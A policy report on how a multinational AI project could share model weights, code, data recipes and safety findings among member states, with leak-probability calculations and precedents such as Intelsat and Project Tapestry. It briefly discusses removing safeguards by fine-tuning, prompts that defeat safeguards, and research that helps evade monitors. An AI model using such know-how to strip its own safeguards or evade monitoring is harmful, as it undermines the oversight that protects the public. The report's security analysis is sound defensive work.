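# Tiered access to model weights and research secrets in a joint AI project

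## Joint AI projects and what their members want from them

A joint AI project is a programme in which several governments fund and oversee the building of one advanced AI model. Its advocates point to older ventures that states set up together because none could easily manage alone: CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; the aircraft maker Airbus; and Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first worldwide communications satellite system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a draft plan by the philosopher William MacAskill, defines such a project as one "sponsored by and meaningfully overseen by the governments of multiple countries". His project would aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

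Members that share the cost of a project still have to agree on what access each one gets. One government might keep a copy of the finished model, another might only send it questions, and a third might also learn how the engineers built it. Each defined level of access, with its own conditions, is called a tier. The custodian is the body that holds the model and runs it for the members, and the host is the country where the computers are located. The custodian and the host can be different, since an international custodian could run computers in several host countries.

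### Using a model, holding it and knowing how to make it

To train a model, a developer uses thousands of chips to adjust the numbers in a very large mathematical function. The chips process enormous quantities of text and other data for weeks or months, until the function gives useful answers. The final numbers, called the weights, form a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model and alter it. Running a finished model is called inference. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies, since only the cost of inference grows with the number of users.

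The developer also gains research secrets, which the book comparison leaves out. These are unpublished lessons about which training methods worked, how to prepare the data, and which expensive experiments failed.

Commercial practice already separates using a model, having its weights and knowing how to build it. A customer with remote access, usually through an application programming interface (API), sends requests to the company's computers and gets answers back, but never receives the weights. The company can cut off this access. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, can run it for as long as their hardware lasts, but the download contains no instructions for building a better one. An engineer who changes jobs leaves the weights behind but still knows the methods. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage remarks in *My recent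 lecture at Berkeley* that secrets are hard to keep because staff move so often between companies and countries. He also notes that new results at one company fairly often surprise the others, and infers that each company knows only part of what its rivals know.

A promise of "access" is therefore ambiguous until the parties say which of the three they mean. A government with remote access depends on the custodian's continued goodwill. A government that holds a full copy of the readable weights doesn't need that goodwill, but it still depends on the project for the next model if it lacks the research secrets.

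### Four criteria

No division of these assets suits every purpose, so each option needs judging on several counts. Four matter most for a joint project:

- Member buy-in: would a government with other choices still join, pay and stay?
- Verification: can a member check what the model does, and who is using it, without taking the custodian's word?
- Speed: how far would the arrangement slow the project, compared with one laboratory under one government?
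- Proliferation risk: if one member or one employee turned against the project, what could leave with them for states or groups outside?

The criteria conflict. Giving every member a full copy of the model would please them and let them inspect it freely, but it would also create many more places to steal it from. Brundage suggests splitting knowledge of the training methods among separate teams, so that one defector can reveal only a part, but he worries that too much splitting could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. MacAskill wants the project to move fast enough to lead its competitors by a wide margin, so that it can slow down, or stop for a few months, when the work becomes dangerous. He counts bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project because a slow project would lose that margin.

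In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a scale that can be used for proliferation risk. It has five levels of security for model weights, defined by the attackers each would probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 stops the ordinary operations of the leading state cyber agencies, and level 5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

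Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company then met level 3, and thought that companies might need help from their governments' intelligence and security agencies to reach the top levels. The companies have had two years to improve since then, so a joint project would need a fresh audit of any company it hired. Security would also be harder for a joint project than for a single company if several members held readable copies, because the project would be only as secure as the worst-protected copy.

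### Who would join, and who would hold the model

MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat and calls it "Intelsat for AGI". The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secret intelligence, and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chance that China joins later. Private companies would develop the model under contract. Half of the computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to a switch that shuts them down. The organisation would own the model, with the encrypted weights divided among the founders. His draft treaty gives members profits, influence over decisions and the right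 to buy advanced chips, but does not list a readable copy of the weights.

Votes in this scheme follow investment. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that agree not to train frontier models (the most capable of their time) would share 10%. Other investors could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. Major ones, including any release of the weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The second condition matters because companies may buy shares but get no vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, slightly more than two thirds. The founders' consent would then be the only remaining check, so smaller founders would want it in the treaty, but MacAskill's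 draft text omits it. He calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow as the pilot proved successful, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Training would move to a limited number of facilities with extensive security controls, which suggests that the weights would be held centrally rather than copied to each ally. The incentive for members is access to the advanced chips that large training runs require. Belfield also proposes an international inspection agency and an agreement to deny such chips to countries without certified regulation, so a government that stayed out of the partnership could lose its chip supply.

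In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies other than the United States and China, pool computers, researchers and specialised data to build a competitive model of their own. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In their view, a country without its own frontier model must either depend on foreign systems or use less AI and fall behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also starts from the judgement that no middle power can match the two leaders by itself.

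The plan's strongest figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left for American laboratories and would have to be persuaded to return. The blueprint's summary does not specify who would hold the weights. In a post on the OECD site that presents the same plan, countries share the cost of training and then deploy the model independently, so each would need the weights in some form on its own computers.

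Brundage proposes a "CERN for AI", in which a small coalition of companies and countries would develop AI for civilian purposes and grow over time. Members would take the steps in an unusual order, first building chips and data centres that meet RAND's security level 5, then agreeing on how to make more capable systems safe, and only then pooling resources to build those systems. The weights would stay in the secure data centres, which need not all be in one place. He argues that control over the model should be separate from its location, so that many governments and the public could help set the rules for a system that very few people can access.

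### Which member wants which kind of access

The leading state needs a partner's model least, because it could probably build one alone. It wants control, which is why MacAskill's proposal gives the United States a majority of votes and half the computers. In return for accepting limits, he says, it would gain other countries' money and researchers, priority access to scarce chips, and domestic recruits who might refuse to work for a purely national project. The leading state has good reason to keep the weights to itself, and even better reason to keep research secrets, because its own companies would have contributed most of them. Anyone who proposes that it hand out full copies of the weights has to explain why it would agree.

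Countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines have a different source of leverage. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose lithography machines advanced chip factories depend on. MacAskill suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China, though he concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today and become plausible only if governments believe AGI is near. This leverage shrinks once the project has its chips and its model, because a supplier then has much less to withhold. MacAskill describes the fear that the United States might then take full control of the data centres. A remote account would therefore do little for suppliers, who need some lasting control over the model itself, which the shutdown switches and divided weights are meant to provide.

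Members that pay but have no laboratory worry most about losing the service. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) describes how the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons. American allies lost access as a side effect that Washington had barely considered. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made a similar point in December 2026, when she said that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year (HotNews.ro, *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*).

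Such a member wants a tier of access that keeps working if relations worsen. That means either a full copy of the weights or a sealed copy, which is encrypted and runs on the member's own soil in hardware meant to stop the operator from reading it. Leicht follows this reasoning to the conclusion that, if frontier AI confers a decisive advantage and the United States is unreliable, a country needs its own frontier system at almost any cost. He has long disputed those premises and still thinks negotiated access is the better bet, but he sees growing evidence for the premises. He also points out that even firms near the frontier struggle to keep up, which is an argument for sharing the cost.

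The project has to give outside governments some reason not to steal its model or race against it. MacAskill would offer them cheap but restricted remote access, a share of the profits, trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In exchange, they would stop training frontier models, and those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Brundage proposes more levels of access, with limited remote use of the strongest model, freer use of weaker versions, and perhaps weaker models in secure local data centres or published openly. Whether such offers work depends on the alternatives, since a government that can download a fairly good model for free may not be persuaded by restricted access to an excellent one.

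### What exists at the end of 2026

By early December 2026 no group of governments was running a joint project to build a frontier model. The plans by MacAskill, Belfield and Brundage, and the Oxford plan, were all still proposals. Several new international agreements sound similar but have other purposes. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that a treaty for the World AI Cooperation Organisation was signed in July. According to China, the organisation's purpose is cooperation and global governance. In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers the security of AI supply chains, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Five of the nine founding members in MacAskill's plan signed it, and Germany and the Netherlands were about to sign,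 so much of his proposed coalition can already agree on protecting chips and infrastructure. None of the five working groups listed in The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* has the task of building a model.

The Paris call for AI safety and security, also from November, commits ten companies to steps such as allowing some independent testing. Six governments back it, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Project Tapestry does train models across borders, but the non-profit AI Alliance runs it under a board of contributing organisations rather than governments. In October, CERN itself signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build Flare, a specialised scientific model of particle collisions described in CNA's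 *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

The closest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The states are preparing a public consortium that will pool their computing capacity and own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers and choose projects, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier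 research lab*.

EFAI's scale is modest. The seven governments are considering a contribution of 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year. That equals about 11,400 processors running continuously, a little under half of the 24,000 in one German supercomputer, Jupiter. Belfield expects a frontier training run in 2030 to require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. EFAI's planned research focuses more on models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science than on general-purpose chatbots. Its founders want both open science and spin-off companies, which may require different rules for the weights. They have not yet decided on what terms the laboratory will release its models or their weights.

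## Sorting the project's assets by what a leak would give away

EFAI's founders still have to settle the terms for their weights, but a spy or a departing engineer could take other things too. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) listed models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and AI hardware as separate kinds of property that Chinese companies might acquire from American ones through hacking or insiders. A joint project needs a longer list, because its members will ask for different items. Four things matter about each item: how easily someone can copy it, what else a thief needs to use it, how long it stays valuable, and whether the project can undo a leak.

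### Weights, with and without safeguards

Each weight, or parameter, takes up one or two bytes, depending on the precision at which it is stored, so the size of a weight file is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes for each. Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral (2025) published in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and takes up about 675 gigabytes at one byte each. At the same precision, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A custodian can slow a theft by capping the traffic that leaves its data centre, but once the file is outside, copying it again takes almost no effort.

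The thief then needs computers, though far fewer than the project used for training. According to NVIDIA's page on Mistral Large 3, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, the model runs on a single server at one byte per parameter. The memory needed is only a little more than the size of the file. Mistral's *Model weights*, for example, gives 16 gigabytes for a model with 12 billion parameters at one byte each. A criminal group could afford one server, but a government that wanted to use stolen weights across a whole economy would still need data centres.

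A leak of model weights cannot be undone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that anyone who holds the weights can copy and share them indefinitely, and can remove the built-in safeguards at little cost by fine-tuning, which means training the model a bit further on new examples.

Developers keep versions of the model without safeguards for testing and further training. Inside the data centre, such a version should get the same protection as the finished model, because a thief could fairly easily turn the finished model into something similar. For remote access, however, an account on the unguarded version gives away much more than an account on the finished model, because it has no refusals or filters, even though neither account lets its user copy the weights.

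Stolen weights lose their lead as better models appear. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, based on an index that combines many benchmark tests. Open-weight models lag further in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts that gap at six to seven months as of October 2026, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

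These gaps may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't tune their models to pass, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would turn the four-month gap into nearly eight months. If a joint project achieved the wide lead MacAskill wants, its weights would also stay ahead for longer.

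A stolen model that can help someone break into a power grid can still do so after better models exist. AISI describes open release of models with dangerous capabilities as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and theft followed by publication would have the same result. AISI says the lag between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare, and a theft takes that time away.

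### Code, data recipes, methods and failed experiments

Training code is text, so an engineer with access can copy it in moments. To use it, a thief needs chips, training data and people who can adapt it to different machines, and the code becomes outdated as hardware and methods change. Özcan and colleagues note that nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone, so a project that shares weights but keeps its code secret still withholds something of value.

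The data recipe is the set of choices about which text to keep, in what proportions to mix it and what to add. The training data fills many drives, but the recipe can fit on a few pages and may be worth more than the code. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, synthetic data (training data generated by a model) is arguably the most useful tool AI researchers have day to day. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, more than better algorithms, may explain most of the recent savings in training compute, the total calculation used in a training run. The article calls this plausible but leaves open whether the numbers add up.

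A method that saves computing power can be explained in one conversation. Chinchilla rebalancing, for example, means using a fixed amount of computing power to train a smaller model on more text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains for 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to that change and the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Both are now public, but if a company had kept either one secret, an employee could have leaked it in conversation, and monitoring network traffic would not have caught it.

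To benefit from a stolen method, though, a thief has to train a model. The same research suggests that the largest gains grow with the size of the training run. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. These experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, and the estimates for the frontier extrapolate upwards by about five orders of magnitude, so the exact gains there are doubtful. If the pattern holds, a stolen method is worth most to a government or company that already has a great deal of computing power.

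Records of failed experiments are most useful to developers with less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and that firms with little computing power find it harder to run experiments. Leaked records would let such a firm use its few experiments on ideas that might work. The records are easy to copy, can't be withdrawn after a leak, and stay useful while developers still build models in broadly the same way. Some will mislead, because an idea that fails in a small model can succeed in a large one.

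### How long a threefold saving lasts

Suppose the project discovers a method that cuts the computing needed for training to a third. Outsiders without the method also improve, and at some point they can train an equally good model with equally little computing. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls by *r* to the power *t* in *t* years. The outsiders have made up the saving when that figure reaches 3, so

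*t* = ln 3 / ln *r* years.

If the field improves by a factor of 3 each year, this takes 12 months. It takes about 7 months at a factor of 6, about 5 at a factor of 16, and about 3 at a factor of 60.

All four rates come from published estimates. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects other estimates of 3 to 4 times a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

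The figure of 6 comes from a newer paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. The researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much ability extra computing adds. They attributed the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data. Their range is 1 to 50 times a year. Two of the families imply 4 or 5 times and the third implies 20, a result the researchers distrust. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones raised the central figure to 9, which would shorten the 7 months to 6.

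The two highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. The paper identifies the models that reached each of a series of ability levels with the least computing, then fits a line over time for each level. The median slope gives 16× a year, and an average with subjective weights gives about 60×.

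The slopes range from about 2 times a year at one level to about 30,000 at another. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that this spread shows the method is unreliable, and blamed two unusually inefficient models for the high results. The author removed both and got 44 and 16. The commenter then withdrew the objection about the two models but still preferred the median. The MIRI author expects about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. At those limits, the threefold saving would last 19 months or about 10 weeks.

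MIRI's measure is closer to what the project needs because it tracks how quickly others reach a level of ability that someone has already demonstrated. It probably overstates how quickly they would catch up with a secretive project. Part of the speed comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and from methods that leak or are published. A project that rationed access to its model and kept its methods private would help its imitators less. Epoch AI's author, who also worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, guesses a rate of 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, which gives just under six months. Half a year to a year is a reasonable planning figure for a method of this size, but the actual time could be shorter or longer.

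Even after that, a rival that has already improved threefold by other means could steal the method and gain up to another threefold, unless its own improvements do the same job. The calculation gives the time until outsiders match what the project could do when it made the discovery, and the project may have improved further by then.

### Why authors disagree about weights and methods

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives priority to weights in its discussion of information security. It focuses on the threat from terrorists and small pariah states, which could never pay for a frontier training run. Stolen weights would give such a group a trained model without the expense of chips, data and failed attempts. A method that cut the cost of training to a third would give it almost nothing, because it still couldn't come close to affording the run.

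Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that securing algorithmic secrets was then more important than securing weights. He was thinking mainly of China, which has its own engineers and large data centres. Such a state could use a stolen method to improve every model it trained afterwards, whereas stolen weights would give it only one model that would soon be out of date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supports the point about methods, noting that developers can use a better training algorithm in their very next run. Aschenbrenner expected weights to matter most once a model could do AI research, since whoever stole it could use it to find new methods.

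The disagreement is therefore mostly about who the thief is. How quickly the secrets age doesn't settle it, because the four to eight months for weights overlap with the three to twelve for a threefold saving. In a joint project both kinds of thief matter. Several likely members have chips and AI companies of their own, so a member that leaves with the methods could become a competitor, while the worst result of a weight theft is that the weights reach a group not bound by any treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats security for weights and security for algorithmic secrets as separate research problems. A project should do the same, because locked-down data centres protect the weights but do little to stop people from talking.

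### Test results, safety findings and unfixed weaknesses

Evaluation results record what the model could and couldn't do in tests. Rivals could learn from a leaked score that a goal is reachable, though the score wouldn't give them any new ability. MIRI's author lists such proof as one reason followers catch up quickly. A leaked score might also provoke sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect from states when an AI project seems close to giving a rival dominance. Full transcripts need more care than scores because they can contain dangerous information, such as the model's instructions for making a weapon. If the test questions leak, developers can train on them and spoil the test, though the project can write new ones.

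Safety findings are the best candidates for wide sharing. Özcan and colleagues describe a study which found that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it. Every developer benefits from knowing this, and it doesn't make anyone's model more capable. Other safety findings are riskier to share. A paper on how a monitor catches misbehaviour, for example, also helps someone who wants to evade it. The project will have to classify such findings one by one.

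Reports of unfixed weaknesses, such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards or a flaw in the custodian's software, are short and immediately useful to anyone who can reach the system. They are also the only asset whose leak the project can largely reverse, by fixing the fault, although it can't undo attacks that have already happened. Fixing faults quickly matters more than it used to. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A custodian that sends a fix to several data centres should assume the fix reveals the fault and install it everywhere before describing it to anyone.

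| Asset | How easy to copy | What a thief still needs | How long it stays valuable | Can the project undo a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | About 1 terabyte for a trillion parameters; a large transfer that monitoring may catch | One or a few servers; data centres for mass use | Roughly 4–8 months ahead of open models; longer if the project has a wider lead; misuse risk persists | No |
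| Versions without safeguards | Same as final weights | Same, with no fine-tuning to remove safeguards | Same as final weights | No for the file; the custodian can close remote accounts |
| Training code | Easy; ordinary text files | Chips, data and skilled engineers | Until hardware and methods change | No |
| Data recipes | Easy for the recipe, slow for the full dataset | Chips and raw data, or a model to generate it | Probably similar to methods, with little direct evidence | No |
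| Methods that save computing power | Very easy; may fit in one conversation | Chips for a training run; gains may grow with its size | About 3–12 months for a threefold saving; very uncertain | No |
| Failed experiments | Easy; a list or a memory | A research programme of its own | While developers use similar designs | No |
| Evaluation results | Very easy for scores, easy for transcripts | Nothing to learn the project's progress | Scores until the next model; dangerous transcripts for much longer | No, but the project can replace leaked test questions |
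| Safety findings | Very easy | A model to apply them to | Often years; sharing usually helps | Rarely necessary |
| Unfixed weaknesses | Very easy | Access to the affected system | Until every site installs the fix | Largely, by fixing the fault |

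## Giving every member a full copy of the weights

Giving every member a full copy is the simplest way to share the weights and the hardest to reverse. The calculations in this section assume nine members, the number of founders in MacAskill's plan, although he would divide the encrypted weights among them instead of giving each a full copy.

### What a member receives

The custodian would send the member the weights as one large file. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI, 2026), for example, has 1 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 1 terabyte. The custodian would also send the code that runs the model and the table that converts text into numbers for it, both tiny by comparison. It could encrypt everything and send the key separately. The member would then decrypt the files, confirm that nobody altered them in transit, and load them onto its servers. After that, the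 custodian has no further part in how the member uses the model.

Sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.28 terabytes in all, can hold the file and leave some working space. Running the model takes less calculation than the file's size suggests, because MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model. It uses only about 35 billion parameters, or 3.5%, for each piece of text it produces.

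Many governments could therefore run a model they couldn't train. BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian non-profit, has access to 1,400 graphics processors, according to Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*. It has used them to train a model with 17 billion parameters and hopes to eventually train one with a trillion. If each of its processors had 80 gigabytes of memory, BharatGen could already run 87 copies of a trillion-parameter model at once.

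### What the holder can do without permission

A developer guards against misuse of its model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate programs that filter questions and answers, keep logs and flag accounts for staff to close. A member with a full copy of the weights can run the model without those programs and can fine-tune away the refusals.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident too, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the damage. A finance ministry that fine-tuned its copy on tax records might end up with a model that helps people write malware, and not find out until someone used it that way.

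The armed forces of a member state could fine-tune their copy for hacking or weapons design. The treaty could forbid this, but the ban would be weak if nobody else could see what the member's computers were doing. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, though the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Governments have more leverage over each other than a company has over someone who downloads its model, since they can expel an offender or withhold the next model. But they would first have to discover the offence, and the custodian would have no record of what a member did on its own machines.

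The holder can also pass the file to an ally or a contractor. A member that leaves the project can keep its copy, even if the treaty requires deletion. The custodian can only stop sending new versions, and the old copy then gradually falls behind.

### Why members would want full copies

Full copies give members the best protection against a partner that later withdraws access. Mint reports that India's push for its own models gained momentum after 12 June 2026, when the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. A government with a full copy would have kept its model running.

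A member with the weights can test the model as thoroughly as its experts know how. It can study the internals, and it can remove the refusals to find out what the model could do for an attacker. It also knows that the model it tests is the one its ministries use, whereas a remote user has to trust that the custodian hasn't substituted another. However, the project can no longer check what members do with their copies.

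Members also get a lasting return on the money, data and staff they contribute. They can deploy the model quickly because they can adapt it to their own languages and laws without waiting for the custodian. However, reaching agreement could be slow because the leading state would be giving away the most.

### Project Tapestry's shared base and national versions

The AI Alliance's Project Tapestry comes closest to this option in practice. Its members start from a shared base model, currently one whose weights are already public, according to the project's technical website. Each member trains the base further on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The project reviews the changes, merges them into the base and distributes the improved version, and the cycle repeats. Each member can also make a national version that it owns and controls.

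Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, calls the aim "anti-capture". "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you," he said at a planning meeting in Paris, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report* (2026). His colleague Dean Wampler discussed borrowing practices from open-source software, including a record of every contribution, reviewers who decide what goes in, and a way to reverse a single bad update. Reversing an update would repair the shared base but not the copies members had already taken.

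In the decentralized training method that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes, every site has a full copy of the model and trains it for a while before the sites combine their changes. Frequent merging requires fast connections. Epoch AI calculates that if each merge must finish within ten minutes, sites with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second can train a model of only about 600 million parameters. A trillion-parameter model is roughly 1,700 times larger. Data centres have much faster links, but the size of the model still pushes them towards merging less often.

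Tapestry's first training result, from 1 September 2026, suggests that merging less often worsens performance. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* describes two experiments across four sites in India, Australia and the United States, with each site's training data kept on site. When the teams halved the number of merges but kept total training the same, the result was about a third worse.

One experiment paired BharatGen with Monash University in Australia. BharatGen had more processors and a better network, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from Monash. A joint project with unequal members could have the same problem, and its strongest member might ask what it gains from sharing. The system coped well with interruptions. When one site dropped out, the other kept training on the latest update it had.

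The teams also tried to adapt a model to national cultures by training it further on local material. Its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not significantly. The Alliance's October announcement, *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026), nevertheless presents cultural alignment as demonstrated. All of these findings are the Alliance's own. It doesn't plan to train at frontier scale before summer 2027.

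The experiments can't show whether full copies are safe, because a leak of a public base model does no harm. A secret project that trained in the same way would have its best weights at every site before training finished. Members might also expose each other's data, because anyone who holds the merged weights could try to extract what the model has memorised. The AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* reports that Wampler counts preventing the model from memorising private data among the hard parts.

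### What Intelsat's members shared

Intelsat is a better precedent for openness among governments, since its members were states building something of commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) lists access to the underlying technology among the main benefits for European members, and "free access to all inventions, technical data and information" among the things members received for their money.

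The actual rules, set out in the 1964 treaty and its companion agreement, were narrower. The UK Foreign Office published both in *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Contractors generally had to disclose to Intelsat's governing committee all inventions and technical data that arose directly from their work for the organisation. Members and companies in their countries could use this material royalty-free, but only for Intelsat's own satellites and the equipment that controlled them. If a contractor built in technology it already owned, the committee was to seek fair and reasonable terms for members, limited to what they needed. Members could also nominate technicians to help assess the designs.

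The disclosure rule excluded rockets and launches. Forethought notes that the US government had a monopoly on launch technology and that the same rockets could deliver nuclear missiles. American arms export rules also made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information about military satellites. The members therefore shared the civilian technology, while the US kept the part with the clearest military use.

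A joint AI project couldn't separate the defensive and offensive uses of one set of weights, because the weights that help an engineer repair software can also help an attacker break it. The project would have to train a separate, more limited model to share.

Satellite designs were also harder to exploit than weights. A company needed factories and test equipment to turn designs into a satellite, whereas a member that received model weights could have them working within days. COMARA's (2025) article on the satellite industry names the American manufacturers Hughes Aircraft, TRW and Ford Aerospace as Intelsat's suppliers from the late 1960s into the 1980s, so shared information evidently didn't push them out of the market quickly. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that governments will share technical knowledge for a common purpose, but weak evidence that sharing the finished model would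 be safe.

Forethought suggests that an AI version could give full technological access to a small group of founders and more limited access to everyone else. That would reduce the number of copies, and the number of copies has a large effect on the risk of a leak.

### How the risk grows with the number of copies

Suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of a leak in any year, and that a leak at one has no connection with a leak at another. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure. The chance that all nine holders get through a year safely is 0.95 to the power 9, or 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of at least one leak. For *n* holders over *t* years, with a yearly chance *p* at each, the formula is

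chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ.

Over three years, the risk is 75% with nine holders and 14% with a single holder. To bring the group's yearly risk down to a single custodian's 5%, each of the nine would need a yearly risk of about 0.6%, which means protecting its copy almost nine times as well.

| Who holds full copies (illustrative) | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in three years |
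|---|---|---|
| One holder at 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Five holders at 5% | 23% | 54% |
| Nine holders at 5% | 37% | 75% |
| Eight at 5%, one at 20% | 47% | 85% |
| Nine holders at 1% | 9% | 24% |
| Eight at 1%, one at 20% | 26% | 60% |
| Nine averaging 5%, with an attack on all nine in one year out of ten | 25% | 57% |

A weak holder matters most when the others are strong. If all nine members keep their yearly risk of a leak to 1%, the chance that at least one copy leaks in a year is 9%. If one member has a 20% risk instead, the chance rises to 26%, and the other eight can't bring it below 20% however much they spend on security. The project would need to inspect every member before delivery and refuse a copy to any that failed, which would be awkward if the weakest member were also an important supplier or investor.

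Leaks can't be assumed to be unconnected if a single attacker targets every holder. For example, a state agency with a 32% chance of success at each site would probably fail if it attacked one custodian, but it would have a 97% chance of getting at least one copy if it attacked all nine holders.

Such campaigns also cluster thefts in the same years. Suppose a campaign happens in one year out of ten and the risk at each site is only 2% in the other nine. Each holder's risk still averages 5% a year, but the chance that at least one of the nine has its copy stolen averages 25% a year instead of 37%. In the extreme case, where all nine run the same software and any flaw opens either every site or none, nine copies are no riskier than one. Real members would have different staff, buildings and suppliers, so the group's annual risk probably lies between 5% and 37%.

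The formula covers theft and carelessness. A member might also give the weights away deliberately, and better security at its data centre wouldn't reduce that risk.

### Whether a leak matters if open models soon catch up

Supporters of full copies can reply that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, so a thief would gain little that won't soon be freely available. They can add that one company's restraint often achieves little because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, another company can publish a model that the first would consider too dangerous to release.

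The reply works for a model only slightly ahead of the public ones. A project could give such a model to every member and accept a 37% yearly chance of a leak. But members might then wonder why they should pay for something they could download for free six months later.

The reply fails if the project achieves the wide lead that MacAskill wants. If the lead is two years, a leak could give a rival two years of progress and take away the project's room to pause. If the project also persuades outsiders to stop training frontier models, fewer developers will be left to publish a comparable model, so a stolen copy will stay valuable for longer.

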